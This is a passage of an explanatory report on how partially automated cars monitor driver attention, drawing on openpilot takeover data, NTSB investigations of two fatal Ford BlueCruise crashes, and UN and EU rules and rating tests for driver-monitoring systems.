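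From the remaining cases, the researchers looked more closely at 749 takeovers with small safety margins, abrupt vehicle movements or strong driver responses. In 43% of these, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. Another 16% involved a sharp bend, 14% a large or very close vehicle, and 11% a vehicle cutting in. Because these takeovers were selected for review, the percentages are not estimates of how common each problem is in everyday driving.

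In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared in it late, or did not match it. These look like silent failures, but the recordings cannot confirm this because the factory system may have had information that the recorder did not capture.

When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 66% of cases, but the typical lead was only 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the system off, so this order reflects the car's design more than the driver's foresight.

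The danger often grew after the driver took over. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

A dip in time to collision after the takeover doesn't mean that drivers made things worse, because time to collision keeps falling until the car is braking hard enough. To stop the fall, the car's deceleration relative to the car in front must be at least the closing speed squared divided by the gap. For a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds and the deceleration needed is 2.5 metres per second squared. Braking takes a moment to build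 up, so a dip is expected. It is still a reason not to treat the driver's first touch of the pedal as the end of the danger.

Wang and Zhou also examined why drivers took over. They fitted a braking model to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have handled the approach beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car closed in faster than the model predicted. For each additional 0.01 per second of looming beyond the model's prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. The measure added little accuracy to predictions based on simpler information, but the finding is consistent with the idea that people take over when the car stops driving as they would.

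These results concern drivers who stepped in, because the collection starts from the moment the automation switched off. A driver who should have taken over but sat watching, as the people on the test track did, would not appear in it unless something else switched the system off. No cameras recorded the drivers, so it is unknown whether they had been watching the road. People who install openpilot and share their recordings are also probably more interested in how their car drives than most owners are.

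## Crash investigations and drivers' own accounts

In two fatal crashes in 2024, the car's driver monitoring system rated the driver as attentive right up to the impact. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered gaze data from both cars and published them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The data are a strong test of the assumption that drivers are attentive if a camera detects their eyes pointing forward.

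Both crashes were silent failures. Neither car braked for the stationary vehicle ahead, and neither driver braked or steered.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) hit the back of a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty. The Honda would have been visible from about 400 metres away, which is 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

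The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he alternated between the screen in the centre console and the road. At 74.7 mph a car travels 33.4 metres per second, which gives these distances:

| Looking at | Duration | Distance travelled | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | 1.4 s | 47 m | 120 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 107 m |
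| Console | 1.6 s | 53 m | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 40 m |
| Console | 1.0 s | 33 m | 7 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 0 m |

The driver looked at the console for four of the five seconds, and the car travelled 134 metres in that time. One passage in the report gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to one second.

The first of these looks at the road was probably his last chance to stop. If he had recognised the danger immediately, taken a second to react and braked at 1 g, which NTSB considers typical for such a car on a dry road, he would have stopped within about 90 of the 120 metres he had. When he next looked up he had 53 metres, which was not enough to stop but perhaps enough to start swerving.

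Recognising a stationary car in 0.4 seconds is difficult, though. On an empty road at night, the main clue is the growth of the car's image (looming), and the Honda's image grew by only about 12% during that first look. People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. NTSB cites laboratory work in which people needed less than half a second of video to spot an obvious hazard when half the clips contained one. In a similar experiment where only 1% of scenes had a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on a quiet motorway is much more like the second experiment.

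Drivers also respond more slowly to hazards after a long look inside the car. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared only once drivers had looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision. Drivers who looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average, and none crashed.

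The Honda was straight ahead whenever the driver looked at the road, so even a narrow field of view would have included it. But each of his glances lasted less than half a second, whereas drivers in simulator experiments needed several seconds to work out the traffic around them.

### How a short glance resets the timer

BlueCruise measures how long the driver has looked away from the road without a break. After five seconds it gives a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings escalate and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops. Any look at the windshield lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally resets the timer.

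None of the recorded looks at the console lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, so the timer never reached five seconds. The system rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. This was correct under Ford's definition of distraction, which was more than five continuous seconds of looking away. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away, without getting a warning. Ford told investigators that after a warning for looking somewhere far from the road, such as the floor, the driver must look at the road for longer to reset the timer, but that this situation is unusual.

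The AttenD algorithm, which tracks recent glances, would have responded sooner. If its two-second buffer had been full when the recording began, it would have fallen to 0.6, recovered to 0.9 and run out 2.3 seconds before impact. The Ford was then 77 metres from the Honda. With a one-second reaction and 1 g braking, it would still have crashed, but at about 36 mph instead of 75. The NTSB cites an analysis of rear-end crashes in which the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

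The driver had also received two warnings with chimes, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each triggered after he had looked away for five or eight seconds. Including the final four seconds, the NTSB calculates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. These glances actually span the last 34 to 37 seconds, because most of the one that triggered the first warning came before the 30-second mark. The total is also a minimum, since the records do not show everything he did between the glances. At that speed, the car would travel about 470 metres in 14 seconds.

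He was looking at the console when the five-second recording began, three seconds after the second warning. If the warning made him look up at the road, he had looked away again by then.

### A phone in line with the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police, the Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. Both of them died.

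This time the system classed the driver's gaze as directed at the windshield for all five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the monitoring camera also took one photograph, two seconds before impact. It shows her eyes open and facing forward, and her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks this object was probably a phone.

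Investigators re-created the scene in a parked Mach-E to find out whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. They adjusted the seat and wheel to match the photograph and had a man hold a phone at the top of the wheel. He looked at the phone and then at markers on and just below the windshield, while investigators read off how the system classified his gaze.

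When he looked at the phone, the system classed his gaze as directed at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. After he put it away and looked at the top of the wheel, the system correctly classed his gaze as directed at the instruments. It was also mostly right about the markers, so a general fault in the eye tracker does not explain the error with the phone.

The camera sits on the steering column and cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but a phone held in front of the road lies in nearly the same direction as the road. More accurate eye tracking might not solve this. The car would also need to detect the phone, or recognise from the driver's behaviour that something was blocking the view.

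The re-creation used one car and one man, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that she could have looked at a phone without getting a warning, but it does not establish whether she did. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

### Alcohol, speed and automatic braking

The Philadelphia driver may also have been looking at the road without taking it in. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found alcohol in her blood. From this result, NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, but its effect is unclear because nobody recorded when the sample for that test was taken. Ford designed the camera system to detect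 distraction, not drunkenness. If alcohol was the main reason she did not react, the system's "attentive" rating was wrong even if she was not distracted.

Speed also mattered, as the crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. With a clear view, drivers could see the Elantra from at least 160 metres away, which gave about five seconds at the Ford's speed and nearly eight at the limit. However, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Elantra and may have blocked the driver's view of it until then. The Ford's main automation module stored data from only the last two seconds before impact, so investigators could not tell when the Elantra came into view. NTSB nevertheless concludes that the driver had adequate opportunity to react, but the evidence for this is weaker than in San Antonio, where nothing seems to have blocked the view.

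In San Antonio, investigators could not determine why the Honda was stopped in a traffic lane, but its driver had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3, which may explain it.

The braking systems had limits that few drivers would know about. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Automatic emergency braking works at higher speeds, but only if the camera and radar together identify a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of zero, and braking required a level of five. The system requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help.

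Ford told investigators that it designed the cruise control this way because radar can mistake signs and bridges for stationary cars, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. It also said it would not expect current camera and radar systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The NTSB agrees that the two crashes were probably beyond the equipment's capabilities. But the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cutoff. Drivers on the Volvo test track crashed because they expected the car to act, and an owner who had seen this Ford slow smoothly for traffic many times could easily form the same expectation.

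These explanations concern braking more than driver monitoring. The NTSB asked Ford to make its new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers early enough to limit how long they look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic braking on during BlueCruise and to limit speeding. The recommendations are not binding, and Ford does not appear to have replied to them publicly.

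### Did automation make the drivers inattentive?

NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on automation. It had reached the same conclusion in four earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes involving Teslas:

- In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a car hit a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.
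- In Culver City, California, in 2018, a car hit a stationary fire engine.
- In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a car hit a crash barrier while the driver was playing a game on a phone.
- In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a car hit a lorry.

Those cars estimated attention from movements of the steering wheel, so Ford's camera was an improvement. It recorded where the San Antonio driver was looking, although the timer did not use most of that data.

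It is harder to establish whether automation made these drivers less attentive. People also look at navigation screens and phones while driving manually, and nobody recorded how these drivers behaved without automation. In San Antonio, NTSB infers overreliance from the driver's long looks away, the two warnings and his apparent knowledge of how BlueCruise worked. This is reasonable, but it comes close to using the inattention as evidence of what caused it. The best support for an effect of automation comes from naturalistic studies that found drivers looked away for longer when using partial automation.

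Investigators also choose which crashes to examine. Six investigations with similar conclusions show that this kind of failure recurs, but not how common it is.

### What crash reports leave out

Federal records could in principle show how common it is. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle has to be towed, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is involved.

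By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. These counts are a poor measure of relative danger because the two companies learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars transmitted, whereas Ford's data programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

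Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 1,000 serious crashes over the same distance. If one company learns of 90% of its crashes and the other learns of 5%, they will report 900 and 50. The first system would look 18 times as dangerous as the second, even though their crash rates are the same.

Even with a complete count of crashes, calculating a crash rate would require the distance that cars travelled with the system on. NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report that distance, but the current order does not provide this data. As with glances, a fair comparison would also need data on manual driving on similar roads, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile.

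One way around this is to compare similar cars with and without the system. An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019 found no lower crash rate for cars with partial automation than for those with only crash-avoidance features. However, the study covered older systems, and drivers who had partial automation may not have been using it.

Individual filings often omit the details that would explain a crash. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a March 2026 collision in Batavia, Illinois, in which a Tesla turning left hit an oncoming pickup and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla's report lists the automation as "Verified Engaged" and gives the car's speed as 24 mph, but the public version omits the crash description, the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road. Lambert infers that the car was using Full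 Self-Driving (Supervised), because Tesla's basic Autopilot cannot make such a turn, but acknowledges that this does not mean the software was at fault.

Other recent reports raise the same difficulty:

- Lambert (2026), in *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*, reports that a Tesla left an Alabama highway with driver assistance engaged.
- Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in traffic lanes with the system engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons.
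- Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add three more, also from redacted records.

A system can be engaged shortly before a crash without having caused it. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports preliminary findings that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and that the car was travelling at over 70 mph when it crashed. If a form recorded only that the system was in use within the last 30 seconds, a reader could not tell this crash from one in which the software drove into the house. The findings do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

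Recordings can also fail. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored camera images and collision warnings saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. Without Ford's help in decoding the remaining data, investigators could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

### What drivers say and what cars record

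Surveys can reveal what drivers believe about a system, which a camera cannot. NTSB cites an IIHS survey of regular users of partial automation from three carmakers. Depending on the make, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. The differences between makes suggest that design or marketing may affect how people use these systems, but different makes may also attract different kinds of driver. People may also underreport activities they know they should avoid.

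Experts' opinions are a weaker guide to what owners believe. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey, funded by the brake maker Brembo, of over 1,000 transport specialists. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse as the leading safety problem. These answers show that the industry is worried, but they don't measure how many drivers misuse the systems.

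Mistaken beliefs about automation do not explain every case of inattention either. The San Antonio driver looked away even though he had driven his car nearly 12,000 miles since buying it new and, according to NTSB, understood what BlueCruise could and could not do.

Drivers' accounts of a crash can differ sharply from the recordings. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, about 8 mph too low. The San Antonio driver remembered no warnings, although his car had issued two in the half-minute before the crash. He told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, according to Ford's notes of the conversation, he told the company that he might have glanced at the navigation screen but "was definitely paying attention to the road". He declined to speak to investigators.

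The driver may have believed his own account. Someone who looks up every second or two may well feel that they are watching the road, and people remember little of glances that revealed nothing unusual. His account also matched the car's rating of him as attentive, and only the record of his individual glances showed that both were wrong.

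## Rules and rating tests for monitoring drivers

Current rules require cars to check where drivers are looking and whether they are holding the wheel, but none requires cars to check whether drivers understand the traffic. Some rules also allow drivers less time to look away at higher speeds. These rules don't support the idea of tunnel vision, because the visual angles stay the same at every speed.

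### What counts as disengagement at Level 2

In Europe, Level 2 systems come under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024. UNECE's vehicle rules also apply in countries such as the UK and Japan. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, notes in *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* that the US does not use UNECE's rules for assisted driving. The Fords in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes therefore did not have to meet them.

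UNECE defines a driver as disengaged when the system determines that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. This definition covers almost everything a driver needs for a takeover, but the car has to check only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the eyes, or sometimes the head, point towards an area relevant to driving. Carmakers specify those areas, which cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel.

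UNECE acknowledges in its introduction that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The definition of disengagement also depends on what the system determines. Read literally, it covers a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else only if the car detects the disengagement.

Drivers who have looked away count as engaged again once they look at a relevant area for long enough. Carmakers set this time, but it must be at least 0.2 seconds, the same as in Ford's timer. A look that short shows that the eyes have moved, but the driver may have taken in very little.

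The regulation also allows a system to reach some of its limits without warning the driver. Carmakers must list any limits that the system cannot detect, and must justify to the approval authority why these do not make the system unsafe. The driver still has to notice when the car reaches one.

### How the alerts escalate

A revised version of the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with stricter limits on looking away. The table shows the latest point at which each step must begin if the driver looks away and doesn't look back, with distances for a car travelling at a steady 130 km/h.

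| Step | Hands-on driving | Distance | Hands-off driving at 130 km/h | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 181 m | 3.5 s | 126 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 289 m | 6.5 s | 235 m |
| Alert to take over the steering | 13 s | 469 m | 11.5 s | 415 m |
| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 18 s | 650 m | 16.5 s | 596 m |

Carmakers can start sooner or skip steps. In hands-on driving, the car must also ask the driver to hold the wheel once the driver's hands have been off it for five seconds, or up to ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. In hands-off driving, it must make this request at least five seconds before it reaches a limit that requires hands on the wheel, provided it detects the limit in time.

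A timer for single glances can miss repeated short ones, as it did before the San Antonio crash. The 2024 version required carmakers to address repeated short glances but let them choose how. The 2025 version adds that if a driver looks up after a request, then starts looking away again within two seconds and does so for at least one second, the car must repeat the request immediately. This rule applies only after a first request, so a driver who never looks away long enough to trigger one is still covered only by the carmaker's own strategy.

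Other changes address the ways drivers adapt to alerts. Systems must be designed so that drivers cannot satisfy a request to hold the wheel by nudging it, as the Tesla drivers in the month-long study learned to do. The 2024 version of the rules required a lockout for the rest of the trip, but only after the car had started to stop itself for an unresponsive driver at least twice. Now one such stop leads to a lockout of at least 30 minutes, as do three escalated requests within half an hour.

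During hands-off driving, the car must also issue a request if the driver's gaze has not moved for a "significant" time, which the carmaker defines. This is the closest the regulation comes to detecting a driver who looks without paying attention. The teddy-bear study gives this requirement some support, but a steady gaze can also mean that the driver is carefully watching the traffic ahead.

The rule for manoeuvres fits the evidence better because it judges gaze against the situation instead of a fixed area. Before the car carries out a manoeuvre it has proposed, it must detect that the driver has looked wherever that manoeuvre requires, which for a lane change would presumably include the mirror.

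### Why the time limit depends on speed

The EU also requires distraction warnings in cars without automation. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the requirement has applied to new models since 7 July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Carmakers can design the warning to switch off while a Level 2 system with its own suitable monitor is active.

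The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require cars to warn drivers who look down for too long. The limit is six seconds at speeds from 20 km/h and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h. Difficult conditions can add up to 1.5 seconds to either limit.

"Looking down" means looking more than 30° below eye level and outside both the windows and a 10° margin around them. This includes looking at a phone in the lap, but not looking at a phone held up in front of the windscreen or staring out of a side window.

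For hands-off Level 2 driving, the UN limit is five seconds up to 60 km/h and then falls in a straight line to 3.5 seconds at 130. At 100 km/h it is 5 − 1.5 × (40 ÷ 70), or about 4.1 seconds. Multiplying each limit by the car's speed gives the distance travelled before a warning is due:

| Speed | EU limit | Distance | UN hands-off limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m | 5 s | 28 m |
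| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m | 5 s | 68 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 5 s | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 97 m | 4.1 s | 115 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m | 3.5 s | 126 m |

Neither set of limits keeps the distance travelled before a warning constant. Under the EU rule, a driver can travel further without a warning at 49 km/h than at 50. To hold the UN distance at its 60 km/h value of 83 metres, the limit at 130 km/h would have to be 2.3 seconds. The technical requirements do not explain the numbers, so any account of the reasoning behind them is partly guesswork. A shorter limit at least reduces the extra distance a fast car covers while its driver looks away.

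The EU's angles for deciding whether a driver is watching the road are the same at every speed. If the rule were based on narrowing vision, they would presumably shrink as speed rises. At 130 km/h, a driver can look at any part of the windscreen indefinitely without triggering the warning, although the field of view at that speed is only 30° according to the road-safety posters. The speed thresholds therefore don't support the idea that vision narrows with speed.

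In 2026, UNECE's World Forum adopted a UN regulation based on the EU rule by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

### The two-second guideline

In 2013, the American agency NHTSA published much stricter voluntary guidelines for in-car devices such as navigation screens. A task should mostly require glances of no more than two seconds, adding up to no more than 12 seconds. A study for the European Commission describes two seconds as the most widely recognised threshold for a glance away from the road, although some researchers propose 1.6. It cites evidence that crash risk rises significantly when drivers look away for longer than two seconds.

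The alert rules probably allow 3.5 or five seconds, rather than two, more to avoid annoying drivers than for safety. A designer can shorten a menu before the car goes on sale without the driver noticing, but an alert interrupts the driver each time. Even for the drivers who received reminders on the Volvo test track, a two-second alarm would have sounded roughly 46 times an hour, and many of them would have learned to ignore it or turned it off. A glance too short to trigger an alert can still be unsafe. At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in two seconds and 126 metres in 3.5.

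### Ten seconds to take over at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. The driver may look away from the road but must be in the seat, wearing a seat belt and "available", and the car checks these conditions rather than attention.

The car may count the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). A driver absorbed in a film passes this test because they still blink and shift in their seat. The test is a reasonable check of whether the car can reach the driver, but it does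 not measure how soon the driver could drive well.

After a takeover request, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, though it can begin sooner after a severe fault. It must make the request more insistent within the first four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, usually at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate.

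Under the regulation, the car has to handle sudden hazards, such as sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, without relying on the driver. The minimum gap behind another vehicle at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, according to the copy of the original text on Lexploria, a legal database. A driver reading a book could not put it down and take over safely in that time.

Ten seconds is ample time to look up and take the wheel, which drivers in simulators usually do within two seconds, but it leaves less margin for understanding the traffic. Lu's participants needed 7 to 12 seconds to count nearby cars as accurately as they could, and 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds.

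Drivers may not spend all ten seconds watching the road either. In the simulator study in the UK Department for Transport's 2025 evidence review, people often kept using a phone as they began to drive. Regulation 157 partly guards against this. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a takeover request, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before it hands over control. But a look at the road or the mirrors is enough to count as attentive, so the car can still hand over to someone who has only just looked up.

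Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for getting the driver to respond, and the automatic stop protects drivers who do not respond at all. The regulation offers less protection for a driver who takes over after three seconds and then steers into an occupied lane, as several did in the emergency tested by Zeeb and colleagues.

### How rating organisations test monitors

Legal rules set a minimum, while consumer ratings reward carmakers for going further. Euro NCAP, the European programme best known for crash tests, has included driver monitoring in its star ratings since 2023. Its tests cover single looks away of three seconds or more, short glances that add up to ten seconds within half a minute, and phone use. Its separate *AD test and assessment protocol v22* for assisted driving also covers hands-on monitoring and how clearly the car shows whether assistance is on.

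Adding up short glances can catch distraction that a limit on single glances misses. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks away for 2.5 seconds and back for one. No single glance reaches the EU or UN limit, so a car that timed only single glances would never warn them. Under the ten-second test, the total reaches ten seconds as the fourth glance ends, 13 seconds after the driver first looked away. At 130 km/h the car has travelled 469 metres by then, so even this test allows a lot of inattention. The AttenD algorithm would have classed the driver as distracted during the first glance.

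IIHS rates partial automation safeguards separately from crash protection. It checks whether the system monitors both gaze and hands, how quickly its alerts escalate, and whether it slows the car and locks the driver out of the automation if they do not respond. It also checks whether drivers can use the system with their seat belt undone, and whether they can steer without switching the automation off.

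IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, days after the second BlueCruise crash. It rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. The systems rated poor included BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both fatal crashes. These ratings cover the design of the safeguards, and IIHS did not measure whether cars with better safeguards crash less.

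### What a cooperative test driver cannot show

The EU's approval test is scripted and narrow. It requires at least one test driver, who has no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the carmaker chooses to allow them. The driver looks at set points, such as their knees, the passenger footwell, the glove box and the infotainment screen, and assessors check that the warning appears. Passing shows that the camera can recognise a downward gaze on a face that is easy to track.

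Euro NCAP asks for more variety in drivers' faces, eyewear and lighting, but its test drivers also follow instructions. An assessor can tell a driver to look at a phone for three seconds and check that they did. Staring at the road without taking it in is much harder to test, because the assessor cannot see whether a driver told to do this has complied.

Testers could check for this by staging an unexpected hazard, as Victor and colleagues did on the Volvo track. But every trial would need a new driver, so repeating the test for each new model would be expensive, and a software update could put the result out of date.

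A short test also cannot show how drivers adapt over weeks, or how many needless alerts they will put up with. Data from cars in use could help. The 2025 version of Regulation 171 requires carmakers to report to the approval authority at least once a year. They must give the distance driven with the system active, the number of times the car responded to an unresponsive driver, the number of lockouts, and how often a car issued five requests to look at the road within ten minutes.

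These reports include the distance figure that investigators in the US lack, but authorities share the reports in confidence, so outside researchers may never see them. The reports also count only inattention that the car detected. If the number of alerts falls over a year, drivers may be paying more attention or may have learned to avoid triggering alerts.

### The dispute over how much to rely on drivers

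In June 2026, UNECE members adopted another set of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The amendments will allow cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, either hands-off on motorways or hands-on on any road. The previous amendments became binding six months after UNECE notified member countries. On the same timetable, the new ones would take effect around the end of 2026 or later.

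ETSC opposes this. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argues that more capable systems make drivers less attentive while leaving them legally responsible for everything the car does. It also points out that eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver's mind is wandering. The studies of everyday driving and the test-track crashes support both concerns. ETSC wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, because Europe has no equivalent of the central reporting that NHTSA requires.

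Some governments share these doubts. During the negotiations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the new features would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one, which does not answer China's question.

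By contrast, the industry group CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers and helped to develop Regulation 171, welcomed the regulation as a safety improvement. The strongest argument for the carmakers is that drivers matter less as the car makes fewer mistakes, so a better system could need fewer alerts. Morando's work partly supports this, since looking away is less dangerous when the car keeps a safe gap and brakes for traffic.

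The argument for fewer alerts depends on how much drivers' attention falls as the car improves. Suppose a system fails ten times over a given distance and drivers miss 10% of the failures, so one goes unhandled. If a better system fails only once but its drivers, now more relaxed, miss 40% of failures, the average falls to 0.4 and safety improves. If it fails five times and drivers still miss 40%, two failures go unhandled and safety gets worse. Carmakers do not publish the real figures. Until they do, fewer alerts are hard to justify on safety grounds, especially for hazards such as a stationary car at night, where the Fords depended most on the driver.

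Tighter monitoring that counts short glances and detects phones is already technically possible and would catch behaviour that current timers miss. It would not help the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle approach and expected the car to brake. To help them, the car would have to detect more hazards itself or make its limits obvious while they were driving. Under the 2025 rules, drivers of cars that start their own manoeuvres must regularly confirm, while parked, that they have read and understood the instructions. Such reminders may not be enough, because half an hour of training made little visible difference on the Volvo track.

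The remaining option is to stop relying on the driver to supervise. At the same June 2026 session, UNECE members adopted a new regulation for automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task within their limits. Such a system removes the need to watch for failures that come without warning only if it can detect when it is reaching its limits. A Level 3 car still has to hand over to a person who may have been looking elsewhere.
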